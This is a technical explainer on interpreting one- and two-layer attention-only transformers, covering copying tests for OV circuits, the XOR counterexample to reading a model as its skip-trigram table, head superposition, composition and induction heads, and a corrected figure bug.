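Reading entries one at a time is slow, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether a head copies. They used the eigenvalues of the OV circuit, $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$. If

$$Mv = \lambda v$$

and $\lambda$ is positive, then $v$ is a mixture of tokens that raises the logits of the same mixture. For instance, $v$ might have positive entries for plural words and negative entries for singular ones. This part of the table would then make plural words raise other plural words and lower singular ones, and singular words do the opposite.

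A matrix of independent, normally distributed random numbers tends to have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many of its eigenvalues are complex. The OV circuits of untrained, randomly initialized models showed a similar pattern. In the trained one-layer model, by contrast, many heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, and 10 of the 12 heads counted as significantly copying. The researchers reached the same view by inspecting the tables by eye.

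One can summarize the eigenvalues with the ratio

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

which is 1 if all the nonzero eigenvalues are positive, −1 if they are all negative, and close to 0 if they balance. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel in the sum. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, calls this the fraction of positive eigenvalues, but it isn't a count, because large eigenvalues matter more. The eigenvalues 10, −1, −1 and −1 give 7/13, or about 0.54, although only one in four is positive.

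Adhikari's experiment is a useful check on the eigenvalue test because the model is so small, with one layer, two heads and a vocabulary of eight tokens. Its input is two names followed by a repeat of one of them, and it perfectly predicts the name that appeared only once. The eigenvalues of one head's OV circuit are consistent with copying. Half of the other head's eigenvalues are positive, and the rest are complex with negative real parts. When Adhikari ran the model and split its output by head, the copying head mostly raised the logits of both names together, and the other head mostly raised the correct name's logit relative to the wrong one's. The eigenvalues were therefore a reasonably accurate guide to both heads, at least in this model.

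Elhage and colleagues warned that positive eigenvalues do not prove that a head copies every token. A table with only two tokens, "cat" and "dog", is enough to show why:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The columns are the source tokens and the rows are the next tokens, both in the order "cat", "dog". The eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 - 3\lambda + 2 = 0$, so they are 1 and 2, and the ratio above has its highest possible value. Yet the head lowers the logit of "cat" and raises the logit of "dog" whichever token it attends to. For example, attending to "cat" lowers the logit of "cat" by 1 and raises that of "dog" by 3.

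The explanation lies in the eigenvectors, which are $(1, -1)$ for the eigenvalue 1 and $(2, -3)$ for the eigenvalue 2. They point in nearly the same direction, only about 11 degrees apart. To get "cat" by itself, one has to subtract one from a multiple of the other:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = 3\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}2\\-3\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying by $M$ leaves the first vector on the right unchanged and doubles the one that is subtracted. The result is $(-1, 3)$, so the entry for "cat" is now negative. This can't happen with a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive, because its eigenvectors can be chosen at right angles to each other, which guarantees that every diagonal entry is positive. But nothing in training makes an OV circuit symmetric.

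The diagonal is a more direct test because each entry is a token's effect on its own logit. Here the entries are −1 and 4, and the −1 shows that the head doesn't copy "cat". In the trained models, the diagonal entries were strongly skewed towards positive values. Elhage and colleagues also suggested counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other, or at least how often its own logit is among the few it raises most. The looser count allows for variants of the same word, such as one with a capital letter or a space in front.

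The diagonal can also be misleading, because a column with 5 in every row has a positive diagonal entry but no effect on the prediction. Olsson and colleagues avoided this problem by subtracting the average logit before measuring copying on actual inputs. One can likewise subtract each column's average from its entries in the table. In the "cat" and "dog" example, this changes the diagonal entries to −2 and 3, so "cat" still fails.

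The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, and it always equals the sum of the eigenvalues. In the example, the diagonal entries (−1 and 4) and the eigenvalues (1 and 2) both add up to 3. The trace therefore doesn't reveal the failure on "cat", and neither do the eigenvalues. *ReDeEP* (2024), a paper on detecting false statements by language models, uses the trace to estimate the balance of positive and negative eigenvalues, because computing the eigenvalues of large matrices takes a lot of computation. The 64 × 64 shortcut already reduces that computation, so the saving matters less. The trace also doesn't show how the effects are distributed. A table with 10, −1, −1 and −1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has a trace of 7, but it copies one token and suppresses three.

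None of these tests captures every kind of copying. The entry that takes " Ralph" to "alph" is off the diagonal, so by itself it adds nothing to the trace or the eigenvalues. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. These heads copy properties that many words share and need not repeat any particular word. The researchers used the eigenvalue statistic for the rest of their paper because it agreed with the other tests and with their reading of the tables, but they regarded it as strong evidence, not proof.

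*Copy Suppression* (2023) applied the diagonal test to a GPT-2 head that does the opposite of copying, lowering the logits of the tokens it attends to, and confirmed the result on real text.

### What it means to understand such a model

Elhage and colleagues thought that whether one-layer attention-only models are fully understood depends on what "understood" means. They compared their understanding to that of someone who looks at the weights of a giant linear regression, or who has a large database and knows what it means to query it. No algorithmic mystery is left, because every parameter belongs to a table about tokens and the rule for combining the tables is known. But nobody can keep the whole model in mind. Reading a single QK or OV circuit would take about 79 years at one entry per second.

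They also called the model a "compressed Chinese room", after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules without understanding the language. They wrote that expanding the weights leaves the researcher with "a giant pile of cards".

Summaries like the copying score make the tables more manageable, but each leaves something out. Elhage and colleagues hoped that decomposing the tables into simpler parts would work better, but they had not found a clearly right way to do it.

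The comparison with linear regression also explains why individual weights can mislead. When two variables in a regression nearly always occur together, the data may not determine how much weight each should get. Heads can likewise substitute for one another. Suppose two heads both attend fully from "in" to "keep". If each adds 1.5 to the logit for "mind", the model makes the same prediction as if one added 3 and the other added nothing. A zero in one head's table therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the rule, since another head may implement it. Checking for the rule requires adding up the contributions of all the heads, which depend on their attention patterns as well as their OV entries.

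Sharing of this kind also seems to be common in larger models. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues studied an 18-layer transformer by training a second system to imitate an attention layer using features, each of which could draw on any combination of the layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the system usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features more often connected seemingly unrelated tokens. The researchers treated this as moderate evidence that the model spreads single attention behaviours over several heads. The evidence is indirect, because it depends on how well the second system learned to imitate the layer, but it agrees with the results from small models trained on skip-trigrams.

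## Whether a one-layer model is its skip-trigram table

Elhage and colleagues described a one-layer attention-only transformer as an ensemble of a bigram model and several skip-trigram models, whose tables one can read directly from the weights. Readers have understood this description in two ways.

On the strict reading, it states a mathematical equivalence. The logit of a possible next token $c$ is then a sum, with one term for the present token $b$ and one for each earlier token $t_j$:

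$$\text{logit}(c) = D(b, c) + \sum_j g_j(t_j, b, c)$$

The term for an earlier token may depend on its position, but not on which other tokens the text contains. On the loose reading, the QK and OV circuits are the right tables to study, and their large entries give a good idea of what the model does.

The 2021 paper gives some support to both readings. Elhage and colleagues wanted "to rigorously show this correspondence", which sounds strict. But they noted in a footnote that a head's attention to one token depends on every token it could attend to, and they called a single attention layer "mostly" a generalized linear model (a model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs, as linear regression does).

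Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research took the strict reading at first, as did some other readers. He showed in a 2023 post that it is false.

### Four strings that no sum of skip-trigrams can fit

The counterexample is a language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model reads the first three letters, the third of which is always Q, and has to predict the fourth. The answer is T if the first letter is A or the second is D, but not both, and F otherwise. This function is called XOR, or "exclusive or".

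No single earlier letter helps. If the four strings are equally common, T and F are equally likely after A, and also after B, C or D. Adding up the evidence from two letters doesn't help either. Let $L(x, y)$ be the logit of T minus the logit of F after the letters $x$, $y$ and Q. In a sum of bigram and skip-trigram terms, it must have the form

$$L(x, y) = k + u(x) + v(y)$$

where $k$ comes from Q, $u$ from the first letter and $v$ from the second. It follows that

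$$L(A, C) + L(B, D) = L(A, D) + L(B, C)$$

because both sides equal $2k + u(A) + u(B) + v(C) + v(D)$. But the correct answers require both terms on the left to be positive and both on the right to be negative. No choice of table entries can achieve this, even if the rules take account of position.

A sum of this kind can still get three of the four strings right, but it must then be so wrong about the fourth that its average training loss is no lower than that of a model that always gives T and F equal odds.

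Rules with two earlier tokens would solve this puzzle. But Shlegeris points out that for any fixed rule length, one can build a similar puzzle that rules of that length can't solve, but that a one-layer model could, given enough heads and a large enough vocabulary.

### A one-layer model that solves the puzzle

Two heads are enough. The scores below are those that each head gives to earlier tokens when it attends from Q:

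| Source token | Head 1 score | Head 1 raises | Head 2 score | Head 2 raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | very low | nothing | very high | nothing |
| B | very high | nothing | very low | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | very low | nothing | very low | nothing |

Head 1 has the right answers for strings that start with A, and B switches it off. Head 2 works the same way with A and B swapped.

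| Text | Head 1 | Head 2 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACQ | attends to C, raises T | attends to A, adds nothing | T |
| ADQ | attends to D, raises F | attends to A, adds nothing | F |
| BCQ | attends to B, adds nothing | attends to C, raises F | F |
| BDQ | attends to B, adds nothing | attends to D, raises T | T |

Shlegeris used enormous scores so that each head puts practically all its attention on one kind of token. Ordinary scores also work. Suppose that head 1 gives B a score of 5, head 2 gives A a score of 5, and every other score is 0. Let each head add 9 to the logit of T or F when it attends fully to C or D. On the text ACQ:

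1. Head 1 gives A, C and Q the same score, so each gets a weight of 1/3. The share for C adds 3 to the logit of T.
2. Head 2 gives A a weight of $e^5/(e^5 + 2)$, or about 0.987, which leaves about 0.0066 for C. It adds 0.06 to the logit of F.
3. T therefore leads F by 2.94, which makes it about 19 times as likely.

The other three strings work the same way, with the roles of the letters exchanged. Shlegeris expected ordinary training to find a solution like this fairly easily, but did not report a test.

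One head could not do it alone. Let $s_j$ be the head's score for the token at position $j$, let $v_j$ be that token's OV entry for T minus its entry for F, and let $k$ be what the direct path adds to the difference. Then the logit of T minus the logit of F is

$$k + \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}(k + v_j)}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the numerator determines whether the model predicts T or F. The numerator is a sum with one term per token, and by the argument above, such a sum can't have the right sign on all four strings. A second head adds a second denominator, which lets the model multiply the effects of different tokens together.

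A single head still isn't a sum of skip-trigrams, because its softmax denominator includes a term for every token the head can attend to. Any token can therefore change how much the others contribute.

### How one token switches off another's rule

The softmax weights of a head sum to one, so when one token gains attention, others lose it. The earlier toy head for "keep in mind" gives "keep" a score of 4 from "in" and adds at most 3 to the logit of "mind". On the text "keep in", it adds 2.95. Suppose the token "def", which begins a function definition in Python, has a score of 9 from "in" and an OV column of all zeros. On the text "def keep in", "def" gets more than 99% of the attention, and the head adds only 0.02 to "mind", even though the entries for "keep" haven't changed.

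Shlegeris imagined a more realistic head of this kind. It attends to nouns in news articles and raises the logits of related nouns. These rules would be wrong in a Python file, even one containing the same nouns, so there the head attends strongly to Python keywords and writes nothing. A list of the largest skip-trigrams would include the rules about nouns but not the keywords, because the keywords' OV entries are close to zero. Someone reading the list would therefore miss that the rules stop working in code.

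Unremarkable tokens compete as well, if there are enough of them. Suppose "keep" appears once in a text of 2,048 tokens and every other token has a score of 0. Then "keep" gets only 2.6% of the attention, and the head adds 0.08 to "mind". The tables also need some interpretation when a source token occurs more than once. Suppose the only serious rival is a token that marks the beginning of the text:

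| Score of the source token | Score of the beginning token | Weight with 1 copy | With 2 copies | With 4 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0 | 5 | 0.7% | 1.3% | 2.6% |

Extra copies make no difference in the first case, but in the second the head's effect grows almost in proportion to their number. A statement such as "A … B, so C is more likely" fits both cases equally well.

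*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) reports that head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B, a language model from Meta, switches off in roughly this way. The head was active on computer code from GitHub, but on Wikipedia articles it attended mainly to tokens that make it write almost nothing. Setting its output to zero made the model's predictions for code much worse and hardly affected those for Wikipedia. This is the reverse of Shlegeris's example, because the head is idle on prose. The cause could also be different, because the residual stream at layer 16 already carries information about the surrounding text, so earlier layers may have recognised the code. A one-layer model has no earlier layers, so the head can be switched off only by the tokens competing for its attention.

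Guo and colleagues also trained a small transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer. Its training text followed letter-pair statistics, except that each of three trigger characters was followed by a repeat of the character before it. The head learned to copy that character after a trigger, and at all other characters it attended to the beginning token, whose contribution had shrunk to nearly nothing. When the researchers replaced softmax with a function that allows all the attention weights to be zero, the head stopped attending to the beginning token. This is good evidence that it did so because softmax weights must add up to a fixed total. But in this model the current character alone determines whether the head is active, and a skip-trigram table can express that.

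Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) proved a more general result in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*. Under conditions that they checked in pretrained models, a head writes zero at a position if and only if all its attention from that position goes to the beginning token. An idle head of this kind can therefore be recognised from its attention pattern. The result doesn't cover how often other tokens, such as Python keywords, partly suppress a head's rules.

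### Olah's reply

Chris Olah welcomed the counterexample. Olah had known that skip-trigrams compete for attention, but had not realised that competition could produce this behaviour. Olah explained that the phrase "independent skip-trigram models" in the 2021 paper meant that the heads are independent of one another, not that the skip-trigrams within a head are.

Olah nevertheless thought skip-trigrams were the right way to understand these models, and compared them to proteins. Biologists can measure how strongly each protein tends to bind to another. If two proteins compete for the same partner, the one that binds more strongly can block the other. The table of binding strengths is still correct, but anyone using it has to take this competition into account. Similarly, a QK entry measures how strongly a head tends to carry out a skip-trigram, and a higher entry elsewhere can block that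 skip-trigram, which Olah called a second-order interaction.

The two-head model supports much of this defence. The calculation for ACQ used only the softmax formula and entries from the QK and OV tables. Head 2's tables contain both the high score for A and its empty OV column. The tables also give the right result for texts outside the language. On ABQ, for example, B switches off head 1 and A switches off head 2, so the model prefers neither T nor F. A list of rules worked out from the four strings alone would not cover this case.

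Shlegeris's objection is that one can't understand an individual entry without the others. Head 1 gives C a score of 0 in every text, but C gets a third of the attention after A and less than 1% after B. To say what the 0 does, one has to know the scores of its rivals and which rivals are likely to appear. (Shlegeris drew the wider conclusion that one can't understand a model without reference to its data, which Olah disputes.)

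"Second-order" is also a slightly misleading description of the XOR case. The effect does involve pairs of tokens, but such effects needn't be small. Here they account for the whole choice between T and F, because the average effect of each letter on that choice is zero.

The 2021 claim is false if read strictly, but Olah's version of it is true. The weights of a one-layer model amount to tables about tokens, and these tables, together with the softmax, determine its output. How much of the model's behavior we can explain by reading only the large entries, ignoring how tokens compete for attention in the softmax, is an empirical question.

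### How good the approximation is

There is little evidence on whether a one-layer model is equivalent to its skip-trigram table. Shlegeris reported in a post that participants in REMIX, a Redwood Research programme, found that bigrams and skip-trigrams described the model "somewhat but not excellently". The post gives no figures, so the result is hard to interpret. One could test the claim by fitting the best sum of skip-trigram terms to a one-layer model's logits and measuring how much worse the sum predicts real text than the model does.

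Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) later measured something similar in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and includes MLPs. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, they split each head's output into features using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to describe a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features at a time. They then tried to predict when each feature would be active from rules of the form "this earlier feature, then this present one". They selected the rules either by the size of the relevant weights alone or with a small amount of training data.

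About 100 rules per feature were enough to describe most features well. The second method used fewer rules and found more of the cases where a feature was active, but it also produced more false positives. The rules worked less well in later layers. Of the examples that matched a rule, 5–25% also contained a distractor that drew attention away and tended to weaken the feature.

These results are encouraging for the loose reading, but the test was fairly easy. For each feature, the researchers compared the 100 texts that activated it most strongly with 100 texts that didn't activate it at all, and the rules only had to separate the two groups. Predicting a model's logits on ordinary text is much harder, because the exact amount of attention matters and many activations are weak.

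### When one rule is spread over several heads

Competition makes it hard to read a head's entries one at a time. Heads are also hard to read individually, because a model can divide a rule among them. Anthropic's toy models from May 2023 did this with skip-trigrams that shared a source token.

Jermyn, Olah and Henighan called this attention-head superposition. Superposition originally meant that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with each other. The researchers thought heads might do the same with skip-trigrams, and warned that studying a single head in isolation could be misleading.

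Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) describes a two-head method in which one head cancels the other unless the source token is in the text. The method makes no errors even with many skip-trigrams, so the heads aren't short of capacity. For this reason, the researchers were soon no longer certain that "superposition" was the best description.

An independent researcher described the pair as a copying head and a negative copying head, although each head maps the present token to the one that should follow it, with opposite signs, rather than repeating a token. In the researcher's view, Anthropic missed a natural way to divide the task because it still thought of one-layer models as sets of skip-trigrams. Having more skip-trigrams than heads suggests overcrowding only if the model works in units of skip-trigrams.

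This seems largely right, because the negative head relies on the same competition for attention as Shlegeris's example. When the source token appears in the context, attention goes to it instead of the present token, and the head writes nothing.

Two other independent researchers looked for a case where the difficulty lay in combining several source tokens. Their toy model reads a sequence that contains two of the numbers 1 to 4, possibly the same one twice, along with irrelevant numbers. There are ten possible pairs, each with its own correct answer. The model has two heads, which learned to rank the four numbers in opposite orders:

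- Head 0 attends to 2 if it is present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1.
- Head 1 attends to 1 if it is present, otherwise to 4, then 3, then 2.

Suppose the sequence contains 3 and 4. Head 0 attends to 3, which it does only when there is no 2, so it raises the answers for 3 paired with 1, 3 or 4. Head 1 attends to 4, which it does only when there is no 1, so it raises the answers for 4 paired with 2, 3 or 4. The correct answer, the one for 3 and 4, is the only one that both heads raise.

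The researchers presented this as superposition, but another researcher objected that one head could solve the task without it. The head could attend equally to all four numbers and let each number support the answer for every pair that contains it. The correct pair would then get support from both of its numbers. One of the two researchers who built the model agreed and said they had used "superposition" too loosely. The two had already found that one head is enough if its dimension is at least 4. But two heads of dimension 1 could also solve the task, and even with larger heads, the trained two-head models tended to use the opposite rankings instead of the simpler method.

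The example is still useful because it shows that a head's QK and OV circuits can depend on each other. Head 0's QK circuit shows that the head never attends to 3 when 2 is present. This explains why the column for 3 in its OV circuit leaves out the pair of 2 and 3, which would look like a mistake from the OV circuit alone. An OV column gives the effect of attending to a token, but the reason for that effect may be that certain other tokens were absent.

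Anthropic returned to the subject in January 2024 with a toy model that resembles superposition more closely. Jermyn, Olah and Conerly generated data from five heads with random weights and trained a model to reproduce their output with only two heads. The smaller model represented the five heads in a regular geometric pattern, much as features are arranged in superposition, but only when most entries of the OV circuits were zero. The model received the five attention patterns as input and blended them with a learned matrix, so it didn't have to produce any pattern by softmax. The experiment shows that sharing heads can help, but not that real heads can produce the blended patterns.

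Trained language models provide better evidence. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement for each attention layer, made of thousands of small heads with only a few active at a time. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, they replaced each layer's 12 heads with about 6,000. Each small head can write in only one direction, so it has to specialise. About 25% of the small heads corresponded to behaviour that the original model had spread over several heads. One of them predicts "you" when "you" followed a similar context earlier in the text, a behaviour that the original model split almost equally between two heads.

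That figure depends on how the replacement divides up the layer's behaviour, so it isn't precise. But it agrees in direction with the 18-layer experiment by Jermyn and colleagues, in which features restricted to a single head did worse. The same experiment gave some evidence that where information moves and what information moves depend on each other in larger models. Features trained to account for both were easier to interpret than features trained without regard to where the information would go.

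These results suggest that, when reading a head from its tables, it helps to list the source tokens with the highest QK scores for a given destination token, even if their OV columns are close to zero after subtracting each column's average. In Shlegeris's model, this would identify B in head 1 and A in head 2. It also helps to add the OV columns of heads that attend to the same token, which would reveal the cancelling pair in Anthropic's toy model.

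## Composition and induction heads in two-layer models

Every head in a one-layer model reads only token embeddings, while the second-layer heads in a two-layer model also read what the first-layer heads have added to them. When a later head uses the output of an earlier one, Elhage and colleagues call it composition. Without composition, a two-layer model would be a one-layer model with more heads, and the same kinds of tables would describe it.

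### Three kinds of composition

A head reads the residual stream through $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, so it can use an earlier head's output in its queries, keys or values. Here $h_1$ denotes a first-layer head and $h_2$ a second-layer head.

| Kind | $h_2$ uses the output of $h_1$ in its | Product that must not be zero | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | queries | $W_Q^{h_2} W_O^{h_1}$ | where $h_2$ attends |
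| K-composition | keys | $W_K^{h_2} W_O^{h_1}$ | where $h_2$ attends |
| V-composition | values | $W_V^{h_2} W_O^{h_1}$ | what $h_2$ moves |

Suppose a text contains "the cat sat", and $h_1$ copies each token into the position after it. The residual stream at "sat" then holds information about both "sat" and "cat". With Q-composition, $h_2$ can use "cat" to determine where it attends from "sat". With K-composition, $h_2$ can attend from a later position to "sat" because "sat" follows "cat". With V-composition, a later position that attends to "sat" can receive "cat" from it.

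Two heads can easily fail to compose. In a model of width 768, $h_1$ writes to a subspace of at most 64 dimensions, and each input matrix of $h_2$ reads from a subspace of at most 64. If the two subspaces are orthogonal, the corresponding product in the table is zero.

V-composition is algebraically simpler than Q- and K-composition. Two heads that compose through values behave like one additional head, because moving information twice amounts to a single move. Q- and K-composition cannot be simplified this way because queries and keys act through the softmax.

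### Virtual attention heads

The path expansion of a two-layer model shows the additional heads explicitly. The model is a product with one factor for each step:

$$T = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_{h_2} A^{h_2} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_2}\Big)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_{h_1} A^{h_1} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_1}\Big)(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_E)$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives the direct path, one term for each head in either layer, and one term for each pair of heads:

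$$(A^{h_2} A^{h_1}) \otimes (W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E)$$

With 12 heads in each layer, there are 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 terms. Elhage and colleagues call each of the 144 pairs of heads a virtual attention head, because it has its own attention pattern, $A^{h_2} A^{h_1}$, and its own OV matrix, $W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$.

The combined pattern adds up all the two-step routes between two positions. If $h_2$ gives weight 0.8 to some position, and $h_1$ at that position gives weight 0.5 to an earlier one, this route contributes $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. Two heads that each attend to the previous token make a virtual head that attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but not heads that attend two back, perhaps because virtual heads already supply whatever is useful about the token two back. In a more abstract case, a head that attends to the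 previous clause and a head that attends to the subject of the sentence might combine to find the subject of the previous clause.

Virtual heads could also suit tasks that require moving little information. An ordinary head can move 64 dimensions of information, far more than is needed to convey whether a text is in the first or third person. There are also many more virtual heads than ordinary ones, and their number grows quickly with depth.

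In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined most closely, however, virtual heads contributed little, even all together. The researchers froze the attention patterns from a normal run and computed each head's output from the token embeddings alone, so that no head could pass on what another had moved. This removed V-composition but kept the effects of Q- and K-composition on the attention patterns, and the loss changed only slightly. The individual second-layer heads mattered much more, so the researchers next studied what determines where those heads attend.

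### The four parts of an attention score

Let $e_i = W_E t_i$ be the embedding at position $i$, and let $o_i^h$ be what first-layer head $h$ writes there. A second-layer head reads the sum $x_i = e_i + \sum_h o_i^h$. Its score for source $j$ from destination $i$ therefore splits into four parts:

$$x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j = e_i^T W_{QK}\, e_j + \sum_h (o_i^h)^T W_{QK}\, e_j + \sum_h e_i^T W_{QK}\, o_j^h + \sum_{h,h'} (o_i^h)^T W_{QK}\, o_j^{h'}$$

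Each part compares something at the destination with something at the source. The examples in this table assume a first-layer head that copies the previous token:

| Part | What it compares | When the score might be high |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | the two tokens themselves | the present token is "in" and the source token is "keep" |
| Query side (Q-composition) | what the destination has gathered, and the source token | the token before the present one is "Barack" and the source token is "Obama" |
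| Key side (K-composition) | the present token, and what the source has gathered | the source comes right after an earlier copy of the present token |
| Both sides | what each position has gathered | the same token comes before both positions |

The direct part is the QK circuit of a one-layer model. With 12 first-layer heads, the score has 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169 terms, excluding those with position vectors.

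The matrix in the last part is $W_{OV}^{h\,T} W_{QK} W_{OV}^{h'}$. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, shows that when the same earlier head appears on both sides, the one-sided products limit the size of this two-sided matrix. For example, if $W_{QK} W_{OV}^{h}$ is zero, the two-sided matrix is also zero. Checking the one-sided products is therefore enough to find every pair of heads that can compose, although the two-sided part can still matter most on actual text.

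*Induction in Both Directions* (Catruna and Radoi, 2026) describes a case where it does. Catruna and Radoi trained small attention-only models to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. A marker replaces each hidden token, so the embedding at the position to be predicted is always the same and can't help to find a matching passage. In these models, first-layer heads gather the neighbouring tokens at every position, including the marker. Second-layer heads then attend to a position whose neighbours match. When Catruna and Radoi split the attention scores of representative second-layer heads into terms, the largest term had the same first-layer head on both the query and key sides.

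They also checked that the first-layer heads were necessary. In the two-layer models, repeating a passage raised the log probability of the right answer by 3.5 to 3.9. Disabling the main head that attends to the previous token reduced this gain by 2.1 to 2.5.

### How an induction head works

An ordinary language model can see the present token, so it can use the key side instead. Take a text of the form A B ... A, where A and B are any two tokens. An induction head predicts that B will come next:

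1. At every position, a first-layer head attends to the previous token and writes that token into the residual stream. The position of B now holds "B" and also "preceded by A".
2. The second-layer head computes its key at that position from the "preceded by A" part.
3. At the second A, the same head computes its query from the embedding of A. This query matches the key at B, so the head attends to B.
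4. The head's OV circuit takes the embedding of B and raises the logit of B.

A one-layer model can't do this, because its scores compare only the current token with the source token, and a match here depends on the token before the source. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that B and the second A share no information at first. In that paper, the mechanism developed during training in a model with only two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLP layers.

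Two matrix products must have the right form. If $h_1$ attends entirely to the previous token, the key-side part of the score is

$$t_i^T \big(W_E^T W_{QK}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E\big)\, t_{j-1}$$

The matrix in brackets must be a matching matrix. Its rows correspond to present tokens and its columns to the tokens before each source, so it needs large entries on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same. The OV circuit, $W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_E$, must be a copying matrix, in which each source token raises its own logit.

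Only the complete products need these properties. The first head can write "preceded by A" in a form unlike the embedding of A, as long as $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ matches the two forms. The first head's OV circuit therefore need not look like that of a copying head.

A toy model makes this concrete. It has four tokens (START, A, B and C) and a residual stream with eight dimensions. The first four hold the present token, and the last four hold the token before it. If $I$ is the 4 × 4 identity matrix, then

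$$W_{OV}^{h_1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0\\ I&0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad W_{QK}^{h_2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&5I\\ 0&0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad W_{OV}^{h_2} = \begin{pmatrix} 3I&0\\ 0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The embedding writes to the first four dimensions and the unembedding reads from them. The matching matrix is then $5I$ and the copying matrix is $3I$. On the text "START A B C A", the second head does the following at the last position:

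| Position | Token | Token written by the first head | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | START | START | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | A | START | 0 | 0.007 |
| 3 | B | A | 5 | 0.974 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The head adds 2.92 to the logit of B and at most 0.04 to any other token's logit. Composition here is only through keys, since the corresponding products for queries and values are zero.

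The identity matrix acts the same way on every token, so the same weights would complete "C B ... C" or any other pair. An induction head needs only one earlier occurrence of the pair, unlike the one-layer heads that complete "Ralph". This is why induction heads also work on repeated sequences of random tokens.

If the text contains no earlier A, every score in the toy model is zero, and the head writes an average of all the tokens. The trained heads instead attend to the special START token at the beginning of the text, and do nothing. Giving START a score of 2 and setting its OV column to zero would add this behavior to the toy model. START would then get most of the head's attention when nothing matched, but only about 5% when there was a match.

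A model can also build an induction head through Q-composition if its residual stream contains position vectors. A first-layer head attends from the second A to the first A and copies that A's position. The later head then uses that position, moved forward by one, as its query. The 2021 models can't do this because their heads don't move position vectors.

### Measuring composition from the weights

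To find heads that compose, Elhage and colleagues calculated a score for every pair from the Frobenius norm, the measure of a matrix's overall size:

$$C = \frac{\lVert R\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

$R$ is $(W_{QK}^{h_2})^T$ for Q-composition, $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ for K-composition, and $W_{OV}^{h_2}$ for V-composition. The score is 0 if $h_2$ can't read anything $h_1$ writes, and it can't exceed 1.

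Unrelated heads overlap a little by chance, so Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score for random matrices of the same shapes. Wang later found an exact baseline. The squared score, $C^2$, is a weighted average of $\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between a direction that one head writes and a direction that the other reads. In a model of width $d$, the squared cosines between a unit vector and $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1. If the vector points in a random direction, each squared cosine therefore averages $1/d$, and so does $C^2$. For a width of 768, this corresponds to a score of about 0.036.

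The score $C$ depends both on how much two heads overlap and on how concentrated their weight is in a few directions. If two heads use exactly the same 64 directions, all with equal strength, $C$ is only 1/8. It can be much higher only if both heads put most of their weight on a few shared directions.

In the original results for the two-layer model, the only substantial composition appeared to be K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads, which were the induction heads. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and less strongly to the present token and the token two back. Most other heads seemed to take no part in composition, so Elhage and colleagues regarded them as roughly a larger collection of skip-trigrams.

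### The error in the published figure

This picture was too simple because of the software bug that swapped the order of factors in Frobenius norms. For K-composition, the product should have been

$$(W_Q^{h_2})^T\, W_K^{h_2}\, W_O^{h_1}\, W_V^{h_1}$$

but the software moved a factor from one end to the other. One of the two versions it used was

$$W_V^{h_1}\, (W_Q^{h_2})^T\, W_K^{h_2}\, W_O^{h_1}$$

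The last two factors of this product correctly test whether the later head's keys read what the earlier head writes. But the first two add a further condition, because they compare what the earlier head reads with what the later head's queries read. An induction head meets this condition because it compares the current token with a previous token that the earlier head has moved, but other kinds of K-composition may not. For example, a first-layer head might record whether the previous word was a verb, and a second-layer head might use this record when it searches from a pronoun. If "verb" and "pronoun" are perpendicular directions, the faulty score is zero even though the heads compose.

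The bug therefore accidentally filtered for induction. Chris Olah, who wrote the correction, noted that the bug "implicitly computed something quite interesting". In the corrected figure, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also use a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The main finding still holds, but the claim that the induction heads compose with only one first-layer head is wrong.

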